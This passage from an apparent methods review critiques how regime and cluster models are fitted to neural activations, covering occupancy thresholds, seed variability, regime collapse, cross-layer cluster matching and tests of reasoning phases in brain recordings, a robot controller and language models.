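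L* probably needed so many states because it was also describing the networks' mistakes. Clustering had an advantage in this comparison because Dave and colleagues used it to extract five automata of increasing size from each network, then kept the one that did best on validation strings labelled by the true language. This selection makes sense for recovering the language, but a description of what the network does should include its mistakes.

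*Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, applies an extraction algorithm based on a network's functional behaviour to a network trained to predict language. This behavioural approach could be extended to reasoning models by counting two points in an answer as the same state if the model continues from them in the same way. Researchers could estimate this by sampling many continuations from each point. But hardly any two points in real answers would have exactly the same distribution of continuations, so exact equivalence would give almost every sentence its own state. Reducing these to a handful of regimes would again require a tolerance, and different tolerances could give different partitions.

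## Regimes that the data hardly use

A regime can look unnecessary because it duplicates another or because almost no time steps belong to it. In the second case, the number of regimes "in use" depends on how many time steps a regime needs before it counts. This threshold matters when the number of regimes in use is a finding. For example, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues fitted a model with 15 available regimes to recordings of a monkey's brain and found 8 in use while the monkey was awake, but only 5 under anaesthesia.

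### Eight regimes awake, five under anaesthesia

The recordings come from electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues kept 21 electrodes, roughly those over the visual cortex, and reduced the signal to 200 measurements per second. They divided about 15 minutes of wakefulness and 11 minutes of anaesthesia into two-second epochs of 400 time steps, and held out 50 epochs of each state for testing.

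In their model, each regime has a small neural network that predicts the next 21 measurements from the previous two time steps, with normally distributed noise added. The likelihood of the test data rose with the number of regimes, K, and levelled off near K = 10. They chose K = 15 and expected the surplus regimes to stay empty. A regime counts as used if it takes up more than 1% of the time steps in at least one test epoch.

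| | Awake | Anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes used in at least one epoch | 8 | 5 |
| Regimes used per epoch, on average | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Changes of regime per second | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| Longest stay in one regime, averaged over epochs | 0.22 s | 0.35 s |

The threshold of one per cent of an epoch is very low. It is four steps, and at 22 changes per second an average visit to a regime lasts about nine steps. One visit of average length in any of the 50 epochs is therefore enough for a regime to count.

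The averages per epoch show that most of the counted regimes occur in most epochs, but some could still be rare. For example, the average would still be 6.6 if six regimes occurred in all 50 awake epochs, a seventh in 29 and an eighth in only one. Counting only regimes that occur in at least two epochs would then reduce the count from 8 to 7.

The count also grows with the amount of test data. A regime that passes the threshold in one epoch out of 200 has a 22% chance of being counted in 50 epochs, but a 90% chance in all 464 awake epochs. Testing both conditions on 50 epochs was therefore a good choice. But the training sets had 414 awake epochs and 275 anaesthetised ones, so rare regimes were easier to learn from the awake data. Training on 275 epochs from each condition would remove this difference.

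The likelihood improved up to K = 10, which is puzzling if the data use only 5 or 8 regimes. Regimes below the threshold may still improve the fit. Or each spare regime may act as an extra random start, raising the chance that one of them begins in a useful place. Occupancies for every K would help distinguish these explanations.

Each count comes from the best of three random starts, and Balsells-Rodas and colleagues don't report how the count varied between starts. They argue that their uniqueness theorem ensures that the difference in use reflects structure in the data, but the theorem can't guarantee that a local optimum fitted to a few minutes of recording has the right number of regimes above a 1% threshold. The difference per epoch, 6.6 against 4.0, is better evidence than the totals because it doesn't depend on one unusual epoch, but it also needs to be checked across seeds.

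### How much runs differ on brain data

Other studies of brain recordings suggest that three starts may be far too few. Alonso and Vidaurre (2023), in *Toward stability of dynamic FC estimates in neuroimaging and electrophysiology*, fitted the same HMM 1,000 times to functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest. Each of its 12 regimes was a pattern of correlations between 25 brain components. After Hungarian matching, they scored how closely each pair of runs agreed on which time points belonged to which regime, from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.99. For magnetic recordings of ten people's brains, with six regimes, the average was 0.65.

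Two unrelated runs with 12 equally common regimes would score only a little over 1/12, so these runs had a lot in common. But two typical runs still differed on about two fifths of the scan.

The usual remedy is to keep the run with the lowest free energy, a score that combines fit and complexity. Alonso and Vidaurre repeated this selection eight times to see whether it picked similar runs. On the magnetic recordings, the best of about 50 runs was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87. On the MRI scans, even the best of 500 runs varied, with similarity reaching 0.93 for some pairs of selected runs but staying below 0.7 for others. At eight minutes per run, selecting the best of 500 takes 66 hours.

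Their alternative pools the regimes from all the runs and clusters them by when they are active. With 50 runs per repetition, the similarity between repetitions was above 0.84 on the MRI scans. The clusters also show which regimes are reproducible, since a regime that appears in most runs forms a large, tight cluster. When the runs already give fairly similar results, the clustered regimes can be less reliable than those from the best single runs. In a second group of ten people, one of the six clustered regimes had almost no counterpart in the first group, while the regimes from the best single runs matched almost one to one.

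Some studies report much better agreement. In *Targeted Time‐Varying Functional Connectivity* (2025), the best of five runs had an average similarity of 0.96 over 100 repetitions. That figure covers only the best runs, so the individual runs may have varied more. *Discovering dynamic brain networks from big data in rest and task* (2018) describes five runs on 820 people as relatively similar, and *Canonical Hidden Markov Model Networks for studying M/EEG* (2026) attributes its very stable fits to an especially large data set. More data probably helps by making near-ties between solutions rarer.

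The paper *osl-dynamics, a toolbox for modeling fast dynamic brain activity* (2024) warns that different regime sequences can have similar free energies. It analyses the best of ten runs, then checks that its conclusions also hold in the best of another ten. This is a sensible minimum, but a check on the main conclusions can miss changes in the rarest regimes.

### How a regime loses its points

In a mixture, EM sets each regime's new weight to its average probability over all the data points. Written out, with $p(h_t)$ for the density of the whole mixture, the update is

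$$\pi_k^{\text{new}}=\pi_k\cdot\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{f(h_t\mid\theta_k)}{p(h_t)}.$$

Each round multiplies a regime's weight by the ratio of its density to the mixture's, averaged over the data points. If that average is 0.8, the regime loses a fifth of its weight, and the smaller weight reduces its share of every point in the next round. At that rate, a regime that begins with a quarter of the data has less than 1% after 15 rounds.

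The rate can change because EM also refits the regime to the points it still has. If these points form a distinct group, the regime fits them increasingly well and stops shrinking. If other regimes fit them better, it keeps losing points.

Assigning each step to its most probable regime can make a rare regime disappear from the labels even though it still has some weight in the model. If two regimes have equal weight, a step goes to the one with the higher density at that point. If the weights are 0.97 and 0.01, the step goes to the rare regime only if that regime's density is more than 97 times as high.

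In an HMM, the probabilities of moving into a regime correspond to the weight. If EM sets all of them to exactly zero, and sequences can't start in that regime either, EM can never use the regime again, because the next E-step assigns it no time steps and the next M-step then counts no transitions into it. Adding a small constant to every transition count, as Harrasse and colleagues did, prevents this.

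Neural networks make collapse more likely because they learn in small steps. A regime that gets ahead early is trained on more of the data, improves faster and is then assigned still more points. To counter this in their more complex switching models, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues keep the transition probabilities fixed during an early phase of joint training. They mention that earlier methods instead push the regimes towards equal use for part of the training. After such a push, balanced occupancies are weaker evidence that every regime is needed to describe the data.

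Suppose a fit with K = 4 ends with occupancies of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.168, so the effective number of states is $e^{0.168}\approx 1.18$, but an analyst who reports only K would claim four regimes. The other usual summaries, persistence and agreement between seeds, don't reveal the problem. Persistence is at least 0.94, even if every visit to a rare regime lasts a single step. Fits from two seeds can agree on 97% of the steps and still disagree on every step that either fit assigns to a rare regime.

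If Carson and Reisizadeh's four regimes had occupancies like these, three of the four names would each apply to only about 400 transitions. Carson and Reisizadeh don't report how often each regime occurs.

### When a regime shrinks onto a few points

A regime can also become too good at explaining very few points. Take a mixture of two normal distributions, centre one of them exactly on a single activation and let its standard deviation $\sigma$ shrink. In $d$ dimensions its density at that activation is

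$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2},$$

which grows without limit. Each halving of $\sigma$ adds $d\ln 2$ to the log-likelihood, or 28 nats in 40 dimensions. The other component still covers the remaining points, so nothing offsets the gain and the likelihood goes to infinity. (K-means can't fail in this way, because it doesn't estimate variances.)

With full covariance matrices, a regime can reach an infinite likelihood without shrinking onto a single point. Any 40 points in 40 dimensions lie in a flat subspace, and a normal distribution fitted to them can become infinitely thin in the direction they don't fill. In the same 40 dimensions, an SLDS regime can reach an infinite likelihood even with 80 transitions, because its linear rule fits some of the variation first. Carson and Reisizadeh's transfer tests may have fitted each SLDS to only about 625 transitions. If so, any regime with less than 13%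 of the data would be at risk unless the software limited the covariances.

Restarts help with ordinary local optima, but they make this fault worse if the analyst keeps the run with the highest likelihood, because a single degenerate run among 50 will be selected. BIC can't prevent this either, since its penalty is finite.

The simplest protection is a covariance floor, a minimum variance in every direction. It keeps the likelihood finite, but if the floor is very low, adding a tiny regime can still raise the likelihood a lot. For standardised activations in 40 dimensions and a floor of $10^{-6}$, placing a component on one activation out of 40,000 raises the log-likelihood by about 286 nats. This is less than the BIC penalty of 429 nats for a component with a diagonal covariance, so selection by BIC would leave the component out. If two activations were identical, a component placed on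 both would raise the log-likelihood by about 573 nats, and selection by BIC would include it. Identical activations do occur, for example when a language model begins two answers to the same problem with the same sentence, so duplicates are best removed before fitting.

A prior on the covariance works more gradually. It typically acts like $m_0$ extra observations with covariance $\Sigma_0$, so the estimate becomes

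$$\Sigma_k=\frac{m_0\Sigma_0+S_k}{m_0+n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of points in the regime and $S_k$ is the sum of their squared deviations in matrix form. With $m_0=50$, a regime of five points takes 91% of its covariance from the prior, and a regime of 5,000 points takes 1%.

A third option is to give all regimes the same covariance, so that none can become narrower than the others. Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026), in *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, did this in their baseline HMM because each conversation had few utterances. But a shared covariance would not work for the MRI study above, whose regimes differ only in their covariances.

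### Rare regimes that are real

Floors and priors stop a regime from shrinking to nothing, but a regime with 1% of the data may still be a real and important one, such as a rare kind of failure. Simulations can show whether a method would find it. Manente, Alfò and D'Angelo (2026), in *A latent space hidden Markov model for clustering views*, simulated networks of 40 nodes at 20 points in time, with three kinds of connection. This gives 60 networks per data set. Each regime has its own arrangement of the nodes in a plane, and nodes that are close together interact more. They used Bayesian sampling instead of EM, so an empty regime stays available and can gain networks later. These are the averages over 20 data sets, when the model had as many regimes as the simulation:

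| Simulated data | Regimes allowed | Regimes occupied | ARI with the true regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distinct regimes | 3 | 3.00 | 1.000 |
| Five distinct regimes | 5 | 4.75 | 0.998 |
| Three regimes, one of them rare | 3 | 2.90 | 1.000 |
| Three nearly identical regimes | 3 | 1.15 | 0.079 |
| No separate regimes | 3 | 1.15 | undefined |

The rare regime accounted for 10% of the networks on average. The model found it in 18 of the 20 data sets, and in the other two the simulated process had never visited it. With five true regimes, the almost perfect ARI suggests that the regimes the model missed had also hardly occurred in the data. Low occupancy therefore did not prevent the method from detecting a regime, as long as the regime was distinct.

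In the last two rows, the model uses about one regime both when there are no separate regimes and when there are three that it can't tell apart, so an occupancy count can't distinguish these cases. Empty regimes can also make the regimes seem more distinct than they are, because their parameters come entirely from the prior and look very different from those of occupied regimes. In the data without separate regimes, Manente and colleagues' measure of the distance between the closest two regimes averaged 0.28, although the true value was zero. Analysts should leave empty regimes out of such comparisons.

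When Manente and colleagues allowed four or five regimes for data with three, the extra regimes stayed empty in every data set and the partition didn't change. Counting the occupied regimes was a better guide to the correct number than their model-selection score, a Bayesian relative of AIC, which was lowest at the correct number in only 6 of 20 cases. But most of these data sets came from almost exactly the model being fitted. Real data rarely match the model so closely, and extra regimes can then be assigned some of the data.

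For real data, they accept a number of regimes only if each regime has more than 10% of the networks and different sampling chains agree on more than 70% of the assignments. They lowered the first threshold to 5% in the simulations because 10% would reject many fits with a genuine rare regime. In an application to monthly counts of events between 45 countries, the preferred version of the model scored better with four regimes than with three, and the chains agreed on 73% of the assignments. The four-regime fit failed only because its smallest regime had about 5% of the 552 networks. That regime may be noise or a rare pattern in world politics, and the 10% rule can't distinguish between the two. Agreement between the chains is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all start from the same values.

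Ragu and Jonelagadda provide a clearer example of surplus regimes. They scored each utterance in 57 mock medical consultations for how positive and how agitated it was, and fitted HMMs to the scores. The likelihood rose with every added state, but beyond eight states the new ones mainly covered brief episodes or single utterances. They therefore set a maximum of eight and switched to a model whose prior favours staying in the same state. This model used 3.3 to 4.5 states on average, depending on whether the scores came from the text, the voice or both.

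For the text scores, single utterances made up 56% of the regime episodes in the ordinary HMM and 6% in the new model. The prior was meant to produce this drop, so the drop doesn't show that the longer regimes are more accurate. As a separate check, a language model divided the conversations into emotional phases. The new model's regimes matched these phases better than the ordinary HMM's did (an NMI of 0.43 against 0.23), but the language model had been instructed to ignore minor variations, which also favours long phases. Longer regimes may also hide a single outburst that a clinician needs to notice.

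More data can help distinguish a rare regime from an artefact. If a regime really takes up 1% of the time, doubling the data should roughly double its number of steps, whereas a regime that has shrunk onto one odd activation will still have only one step. The added data should consist of new sequences, and enough of them for the regime to appear. If a regime occurs in one answer out of 100, it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

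### Occupancy within each sequence

Pooled occupancies can be balanced even if the regime never changes within a sequence. Suppose 12 people each spend their whole scan in a different regime. All 12 regimes are equally common and the effective number of states is 12, but the regimes capture only differences between people, not changes over time.

Ahrends, Stevner and colleagues (2022), in *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*, studied this problem in scans of up to 200 people. For each person, they measured the share of time spent in that person's most common regime, then averaged these shares across people. This average is close to 1/K if everyone uses all K regimes equally, and 1 if nobody ever switches. With 12 regimes, its mean over many fits ranged from 0.36 to 0.55, depending on how they divided the brain into regions.

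Fewer observations and more parameters per regime both made the models more static. Going from 50 to 100 regions, for example, raises the number of parameters per regime from about 1,290 to 5,060. In simulations, large differences between people also made the models more static. Pooling answers from several language models, or answers to problems on very different subjects, could have the same effect.

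Real differences between sequences can also lead them to use different regimes. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues applied a four-regime model to satellite measurements of vegetation in Africa. The Sahara and the Congo stayed mostly in one regime, while two or three alternated over Ethiopia, the Sahel and South Africa. Reporting a single set of occupancies for the continent would hide this variation. In a separate fit to the whole continent, with four regimes allowed for the four seasons, only three recurring seasonal regimes appeared.

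A useful report therefore lists, for every seed, how many time steps each regime covers, how many separate visits there are to it and how many sequences it occurs in. It should include the seeds that the analyst discarded, with their likelihoods. For each sequence, it should give the share of time steps in the most common regime. If the number of regimes in use is a finding, the report should give that number at several occupancy thresholds. In *Temporal Dynamics and Developmental Maturation of Salience, Default and Central-Executive Network Interactions* (2016), an HMM fitted to one group's brain scans had 19 states with some occupancy, but only three with more than 10%.

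## Matching clusters across layers

Researchers also try to follow clusters from one layer of a network to the next. This is harder than comparing clusters across seeds, because a cluster may really split or disappear between layers. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) clustered the activations of GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that controls humanoid robots, at many points and then tried to give the clusters consistent names.

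### Clusters in a robot controller

GR00T N1.5 has two parts. A vision-language model processes the camera image and a written instruction. An action decoder then turns random noise into joint movements in four rounds, called diffusion timesteps. The decoder's cross-attention layers take the vision-language model's output as input.

Wulff and colleagues ran the model on 24,000 samples, 1,000 from each of 24 tabletop tasks, most of which involve picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. They recorded activations at one layer of the vision-language model and at eight cross-attention layers of the decoder in each of the four timesteps. They clustered each of the resulting 33 sets of vectors separately.

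Their method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every sample in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. It has no fixed K, but it stops when the closest clusters are further apart than a chosen distance, so this threshold sets K indirectly. The researchers tried a range of thresholds for each layer and kept those that gave the best results. These are the averages over the 33 sets:

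| Vectors | Clusters | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15,704 | 0.08 |
| Weighted by attention | 3,835 | 0.14 |
| Reduced to 100 dimensions by PCA | 26 | 0.13 |
| Weighted, then reduced by PCA | 7 | 0.16 |

The unmodified vectors gave about 1.5 samples per cluster, so they were barely grouped at all. The number of clusters generally fell from the first timestep to the last. Wulff and colleagues interpret this as growing organisation. But they list one threshold per layer for all four timesteps, so the number would also fall if removing the noise merely brought all the points closer together.

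They also found that a layer's clusters stayed fairly consistent across timesteps, and that clusters became more consistent near the output. In the last decoder layer they studied, the largest clusters differed about 20% more in arm position than those in the vision-language model.

Consistency between layers is weak evidence when the clusters come from the weighted vectors. Weighting replaces the decoder's own activations with the vision-language model's output, which is the same for every decoder layer, and multiplies it by weights based on how much attention the layer pays to each token. These weights vary little under the paper's formula, which applies a softmax to average attention shares between 0 and 1. A token with 20% of the attention gets only 1.22 times the weight of a token with none. If the software follows this formula, the layers' weighted vectors are nearly identical, and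 their clusters should agree whatever the decoder does.

### A pairing for every cluster

Wulff and colleagues used Hungarian matching to name the clusters consistently, pairing them by how many samples they share. In this invented example, an earlier layer has clusters A to D and a later layer has clusters 1 to 4. The table shows how 1,000 samples from the earlier clusters are distributed among the later ones.

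| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 380 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **B** | 10 | 150 | 135 | 5 |
| **C** | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| **D** | 95 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The best one-to-one pairing is A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4, which keeps 587 samples under the same name. The pairs are very different in quality:

| Pair | Share of the old cluster that moved to the new one | Share of the new cluster that came from the old one | Jaccard index |
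|---|---|---|---|
| A and 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| B and 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| C and 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| D and 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The Jaccard index is the number of samples two clusters share divided by the number in at least one of the two clusters. Only A clearly persists. B splits almost evenly between clusters 2 and 3, and C breaks up. Nearly all of D joins cluster 1, but cluster 1 is already matched to A, so D is paired with a cluster that contains only two of D's 100 samples. Random assignment would put about six there. A diagram that gave matched clusters the same colour would still show D continuing into the later layer.

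Researchers should therefore report an overlap score with every matched name. Wulff and colleagues computed the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared samples by the size of the smaller cluster. The overlap coefficient equals the larger of the two shares in the table, so it can't distinguish a cluster that persists from one that splits or merges. It is also always 1 when a single-sample cluster lies inside a larger one. They left the unmodified vectors out of this comparison because so many samples were alone in their clusters.

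*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching SAE features by encoder direction and by decoder direction can pair the same two features even if they aren't very similar in either direction.

Matching clusters with two measures is more informative than using one score, because two measures can distinguish a merge from a split. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) matched groups of neurons between consecutive layers of language models trained to rank search results. They measured the share of the old group's output that went to the new group, and the share of the new group's input that came from the old one. A group has persisted if both shares are high, merged if only the first is high, split if only the second is high, and disappeared if both are low. Most groups disappeared or split.

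However, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the shares only for matched pairs. In the example above, this rule would count D as a disappearance, even though its shares with cluster 1 (0.95 and 0.18) indicate a merger. One-to-one matching can therefore overcount disappearances and undercount mergers. Calculating both shares for every cell of the overlap table avoids this.

Cazabet and Rossetti (2019), in *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, review methods for tracking groups, such as groups of friends, in networks that change over time. They note that giving each group a single lasting label loses information when two groups merge. An alternative is to draw an arrow from each group to every group that continues it, so that a split has several outgoing arrows and a merger has several incoming ones. The visualisation tool in *LatentFlow* (2026) similarly draws the flow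 of samples between clusters at different layers.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) avoids using the same cluster names across layers by recording the sequence of cluster numbers that each input passes through. But seven clusters at each of eight layers allow 5.8 million sequences, so many of the paths that 24,000 samples take could be rare.

A high overlap score shows that the same samples stay together at both layers, but not that the network groups them for the same reason. In the robot data, consecutive samples from one episode are ten frames apart and often look nearly alike, so they will probably stay together at any layer. A useful baseline would be to cluster the camera images or joint positions directly and measure how well those clusters match the network's.

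### Chains and reference layers

Wulff and colleagues don't say whether they matched each layer to the previous one or all layers to a single reference. Matching each layer to the previous one can follow a cluster as it gradually changes, but one bad match affects the cluster names in every later layer.

Suppose an early layer has clusters P and Q with 100 samples each. In the middle layer, cluster Y has 51 samples from P and 49 from Q, and cluster X has the rest. In a late layer, the original groups return almost unchanged as P′ and Q′. P′ has 95 samples from P and five from Q, and Q′ has the rest. If the five samples from P that are missing from P′ were all in Y, and the five from Q that are in P′ were all in X, then Y shares 46 samples with P′ and 54 with Q′. Matching each cluster to the one it overlaps most in the next layer therefore links P to Y and then to Q′. Matching the early layer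 directly to the late layer pairs P with P′, which contains 95% of P's samples.

Checking the overlap scores would have revealed the problem. The two steps in the chain keep 51% and 54% of the samples together, barely above the 50% that the best match between two clusters and two others always keeps. A likely place for such a mistake is GR00T's first diffusion timestep, when the decoder has barely begun to remove the noise.

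Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared chained and direct matching on SAE features from the language model Gemma 2. They matched features by the SAEs' weights, then had another language model judge whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Chained matches worked adequately for nearby layers but became worse than direct matches as the distance between layers grew. With direct matching, features stayed quite similar for about five layers. They acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one counterpart.

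*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks SAE features through training. To limit the effect of poor matches, it accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.5 and otherwise ends the chain of matches. This threshold affects how long features appear to survive, so it is worth trying several values.

Matching every layer to one reference layer stops errors from accumulating, but it makes the cluster names depend on that layer. A cluster that doesn't exist in the reference layer can't get its own name, and a noisy reference layer makes the names in all the other layers unreliable. This method can also fail to match a cluster that changes a little at every layer until it shares few samples with its counterpart in the reference layer.

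Cazabet and Rossetti compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one while somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. Chaining treats the repaired ship as the original, while direct matching treats the second ship as the original. Either choice can be reasonable, so researchers should state which they made. A cluster's name is much more trustworthy if both methods assign it with high overlap scores.

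### Which layer to report

Studies that fit regimes at only one layer don't have to match clusters across layers, but their results depend on which layer they use. Harrasse and colleagues fitted their switching model at many depths and plotted the number of regimes, persistence, distance from uniform and spectral gap. In shallow layers, these statistics were noisy and differed little between base and reasoning models. In the deepest layers, the distance from uniform fell and the spectral gap grew. The researchers suggest that activations there collapse into a few modes for predicting the next token.

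For these reasons, they argue for a middle layer: 22 for Llama-8B, 28 for Qwen-14B and 20 for Qwen-1.5B. But their results for individual benchmarks come from the final layers (31, 47 and 27), and the main results table contains the averages of those results. For the 32B models, they pool figures from several runs and layers without naming the layers.

Another table averages the middle and final layers for the three smaller pairs. If both layers have equal weight, we can recover the middle layer's value by doubling this average and subtracting the final layer's value. These are the resulting numbers of regimes, averaged over the four benchmarks:

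| Pair | Final layer: base, reasoning | Middle layer: base, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 5.00, 4.45 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 2.30, 5.55 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 3.63, 5.55 |

The number of regimes in Qwen-1.5B increases greatly after reasoning training at both the middle and final layers. In Llama-8B, it falls at the middle layer. Qwen-14B's average still rises at the middle layer, but its result on MMLU-Pro depends on the layer. The base model has 3.0 regimes and the reasoning model 6.2 at the final layer, compared with about 6.5 and 6.4 at the middle layer.

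For Qwen-1.5B's base model on MMLU-Pro, the middle layer averages about 1.2 regimes over five seeds, probably because BIC selected a single regime in four of them. Those four fits would have no switching to compare with the reasoning model's. The distance from uniform is more robust because its average is higher in the reasoning model at both layers for all three pairs.

Harrasse and colleagues steered Llama-8B and Qwen-1.5B at the final layer, but used the middle layers to test whether one model's linear rules could predict its partner's activations. The regimes in these two experiments may therefore be quite different. An overlap table would show how closely they correspond, since each layer provides one activation per sentence.

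The researchers also interpret depth flexibly, with two plausible explanations that together can fit either stronger or weaker results near the output. Swapping the regimes' rules hurt prediction more in later layers, which they interpret as reasoning structure consolidating with depth. They attribute the worse statistics in the deepest layers to the network preparing its output.

Choosing a layer after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. If two models don't differ, and a test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference at any given layer, testing five independent layers raises the chance of at least one false finding to 23%. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real increase is usually smaller, but readers can't allow for it unless they know how many layers the researchers tried.

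Harrasse and colleagues show their sweep, which is good practice. However, they justify choosing the middle layers partly by those layers' high number of regimes and distance from uniform, which are also outcomes of the study. Picking a layer where an outcome is high tends to exaggerate that outcome. Their observation that base and reasoning models differ across most of the depth range is better evidence than the value at any chosen layer. A new study could choose the layer on one set of problems and report the results on another.

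### Projection and scale

The projection is another choice of this kind. Wulff and colleagues' average number of clusters fell from 15,704 with the unmodified vectors to 26 with the PCA version, but they also raised the distance threshold for the vision-language model from 9.0 to 80.0. PCA alone can't increase the distance between two points, so they must have either rescaled the vectors or allowed much wider clusters. The paper doesn't explain the change.

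Rescaling can change a partition even if the projection and K stay the same. For example, standardising both coordinates of the long rectangle from earlier turns it into a square, which has two equally good cuts instead of one. Neither scale is correct in general. Standardising stops a few large coordinates from dominating the distances, but it amplifies coordinates that may be mostly noise.

Balagansky and colleagues found that scale also affects matching. An SAE feature in their study is active only above a learned threshold, and these thresholds tend to grow with the size of the activations. Including the thresholds in the weights changed which features were paired and improved the matches.

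Up to about layer 10, hardly any matched features had the same meaning. But the SAEs for the first five layers had very different average numbers of active features, from 59 to 141. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar numbers, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations considerably better, so some of the apparent difference between early and late layers came from the SAEs' settings.

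Researchers can test these choices together. Three layers, two projections and two ways of scaling give 12 combinations, and the fits take little compute for models this small. Reporting the main comparison for all 12 would show whether its result holds in nearly all of them or only in the one the researchers happened to choose.

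## Comparing regimes with named phases of reasoning

A partition can be the same for every seed, layer and projection and still not match any phase of reasoning. Testing for a match requires labels assigned independently of the fit, usually by a person or a language model that reads the text. Two studies from 2026 ran this test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and reached opposite conclusions. Gupta and Kumar found practically no match between regimes and phases in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*. Harrasse and colleagues, who also tested other models, found regimes that specialise in particular stages.

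### An SLDS that missed the phases

Gupta and Kumar recorded activations at layer 16 for 997 of the model's answers to MATH benchmark problems. They fitted an SLDS and compared its regimes with labelled phases. The NMI never exceeded 0.005 in three experimental conditions and over a range of settings. With two equally common regimes and two equally common phases, an NMI of 0.005 means that the labels agree on 54% of steps, compared with 50% by chance.

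The regimes were instead associated with position in the answer (χ² = 2,343) and with the type of token (χ² = 293). Gupta and Kumar conclude that the SLDS had captured position and token type. These χ² values can't be compared directly with NMI, because NMI measures how strong an association is, while χ² also grows in proportion to the number of observations $n$. For weak associations, χ² is roughly $2n$ times the mutual information in nats, so one can be converted into the other. The table's conversions assume that every labelling has four equally common classes.

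| Steps | NMI of regimes with position | NMI of regimes with token type | χ² of regimes with phases, if their NMI is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 139 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 1,390 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 13,900 |

If each answer contributed a thousand tokens, there would be about a million steps, and the regimes would track position even less closely than an NMI of 0.005 indicates. There is another reason to suspect that the link with position is weak. Phases tend to come in order, with the setup early and the answer late, so following position closely should by itself make regimes agree somewhat with the phases. Reporting NMI for position and token type as well would settle this.

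Errors in the phase labels are unlikely to explain such a low NMI. If two regimes matched two phases perfectly but 30% of the phase labels were wrong, the NMI would still be 0.12. About 46% of the labels would have to be wrong to bring it down to 0.005.

### How PCA can lose a phase

PCA keeps the directions with the greatest variance, and these need not be the directions in which phases differ. Suppose two phases are equally common, their means are $\delta$ apart along some direction, and the standard deviation within each phase is $\sigma$. The total variance in that direction is

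$$\sigma^2+\frac{\delta^2}{4},$$

but how well the direction separates the phases depends on $\delta/\sigma$. A direction can have a large variance because $\sigma$ is large, which makes the phases harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is independent of the phase and has a standard deviation of 10. The second has a standard deviation of 1 within each phase, and its mean is 0 in one phase and 4 in the other. Its total variance is 5, compared with 100 for the first coordinate. PCA with one direction keeps the first coordinate, which holds 95% of the variance. It discards the second, which would identify the phase correctly 97.7% of the time, so no regime model fitted afterwards can recover the phase.

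K-means would miss these phases even without PCA, because it would split the data in two along the first coordinate, which has the larger spread. A Gaussian mixture or SLDS with full covariances could find them if given both coordinates, because rescaling a coordinate doesn't change which of the model's fits is best. The SLDS therefore misses the phases because of the PCA projection.

Gupta and Kumar found no correlation between the PCA directions and the directions that separate phases (Spearman's ρ = −0.025, p = 0.78). They write that this explains why standard dimensionality reduction "systematically discards the phase signal". "Systematically" is too strong, because if variance and separation are unrelated, PCA keeps about as much phase signal as a random choice of directions would. The p-value implies that they compared roughly 125 directions, so keeping ten would preserve about 8% of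 the signal on average, and keeping half would preserve about half.

The second-largest direction did contain some phase signal. At phase boundaries, activations shifted along it by 0.29 standard deviations (p = 8.5 × 10⁻⁶). This shift is statistically clear but very small. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by 88%, and the best cut-off between them classifies only 56% of cases correctly.

### Does the failure show that reasoning is continuous?

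Gupta and Kumar conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a continuous process and that models with discrete phases will systematically underfit it. Their PCA result undermines this conclusion. If the projection removed most of the phase signal before the fit, the SLDS would have failed whether the phases were discrete or continuous. It could also have failed because the phases are clearer at another layer, or because they don't differ in their linear rules. The result is good evidence that this method does not recover those phases at this layer, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

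The link with position is consistent with a continuous process. If activations drift gradually through an answer, an SLDS fitted to them could divide the drift into early, middle and late regimes, much as k-means cuts a long rectangle in half.

Other studies show that activations contain information about phases. According to a summary of Jeong and colleagues' *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), operations such as problem formulation, goal decomposition and deduction are separable in held-out representations, most clearly in the middle layers. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that the steps of mathematical answers occupy different subspaces, which become more separable with depth. They found this structure in base models too, and write that reasoning training mainly speeds up the approach to the end of the answer. This conflicts with Harrasse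 and colleagues' view that such training reorganises the dynamics.

The model that Gupta and Kumar studied has at least one sharp switch, between its reasoning and its final answer. The case study *reasoning residual stream shift* found that the model's activations in these two phases are linearly separable across many layers, and that the difference flips sign abruptly at the boundary. But the model marks that boundary with a special tag, so we can't infer from the flip whether the phases within the reasoning also have sharp boundaries.

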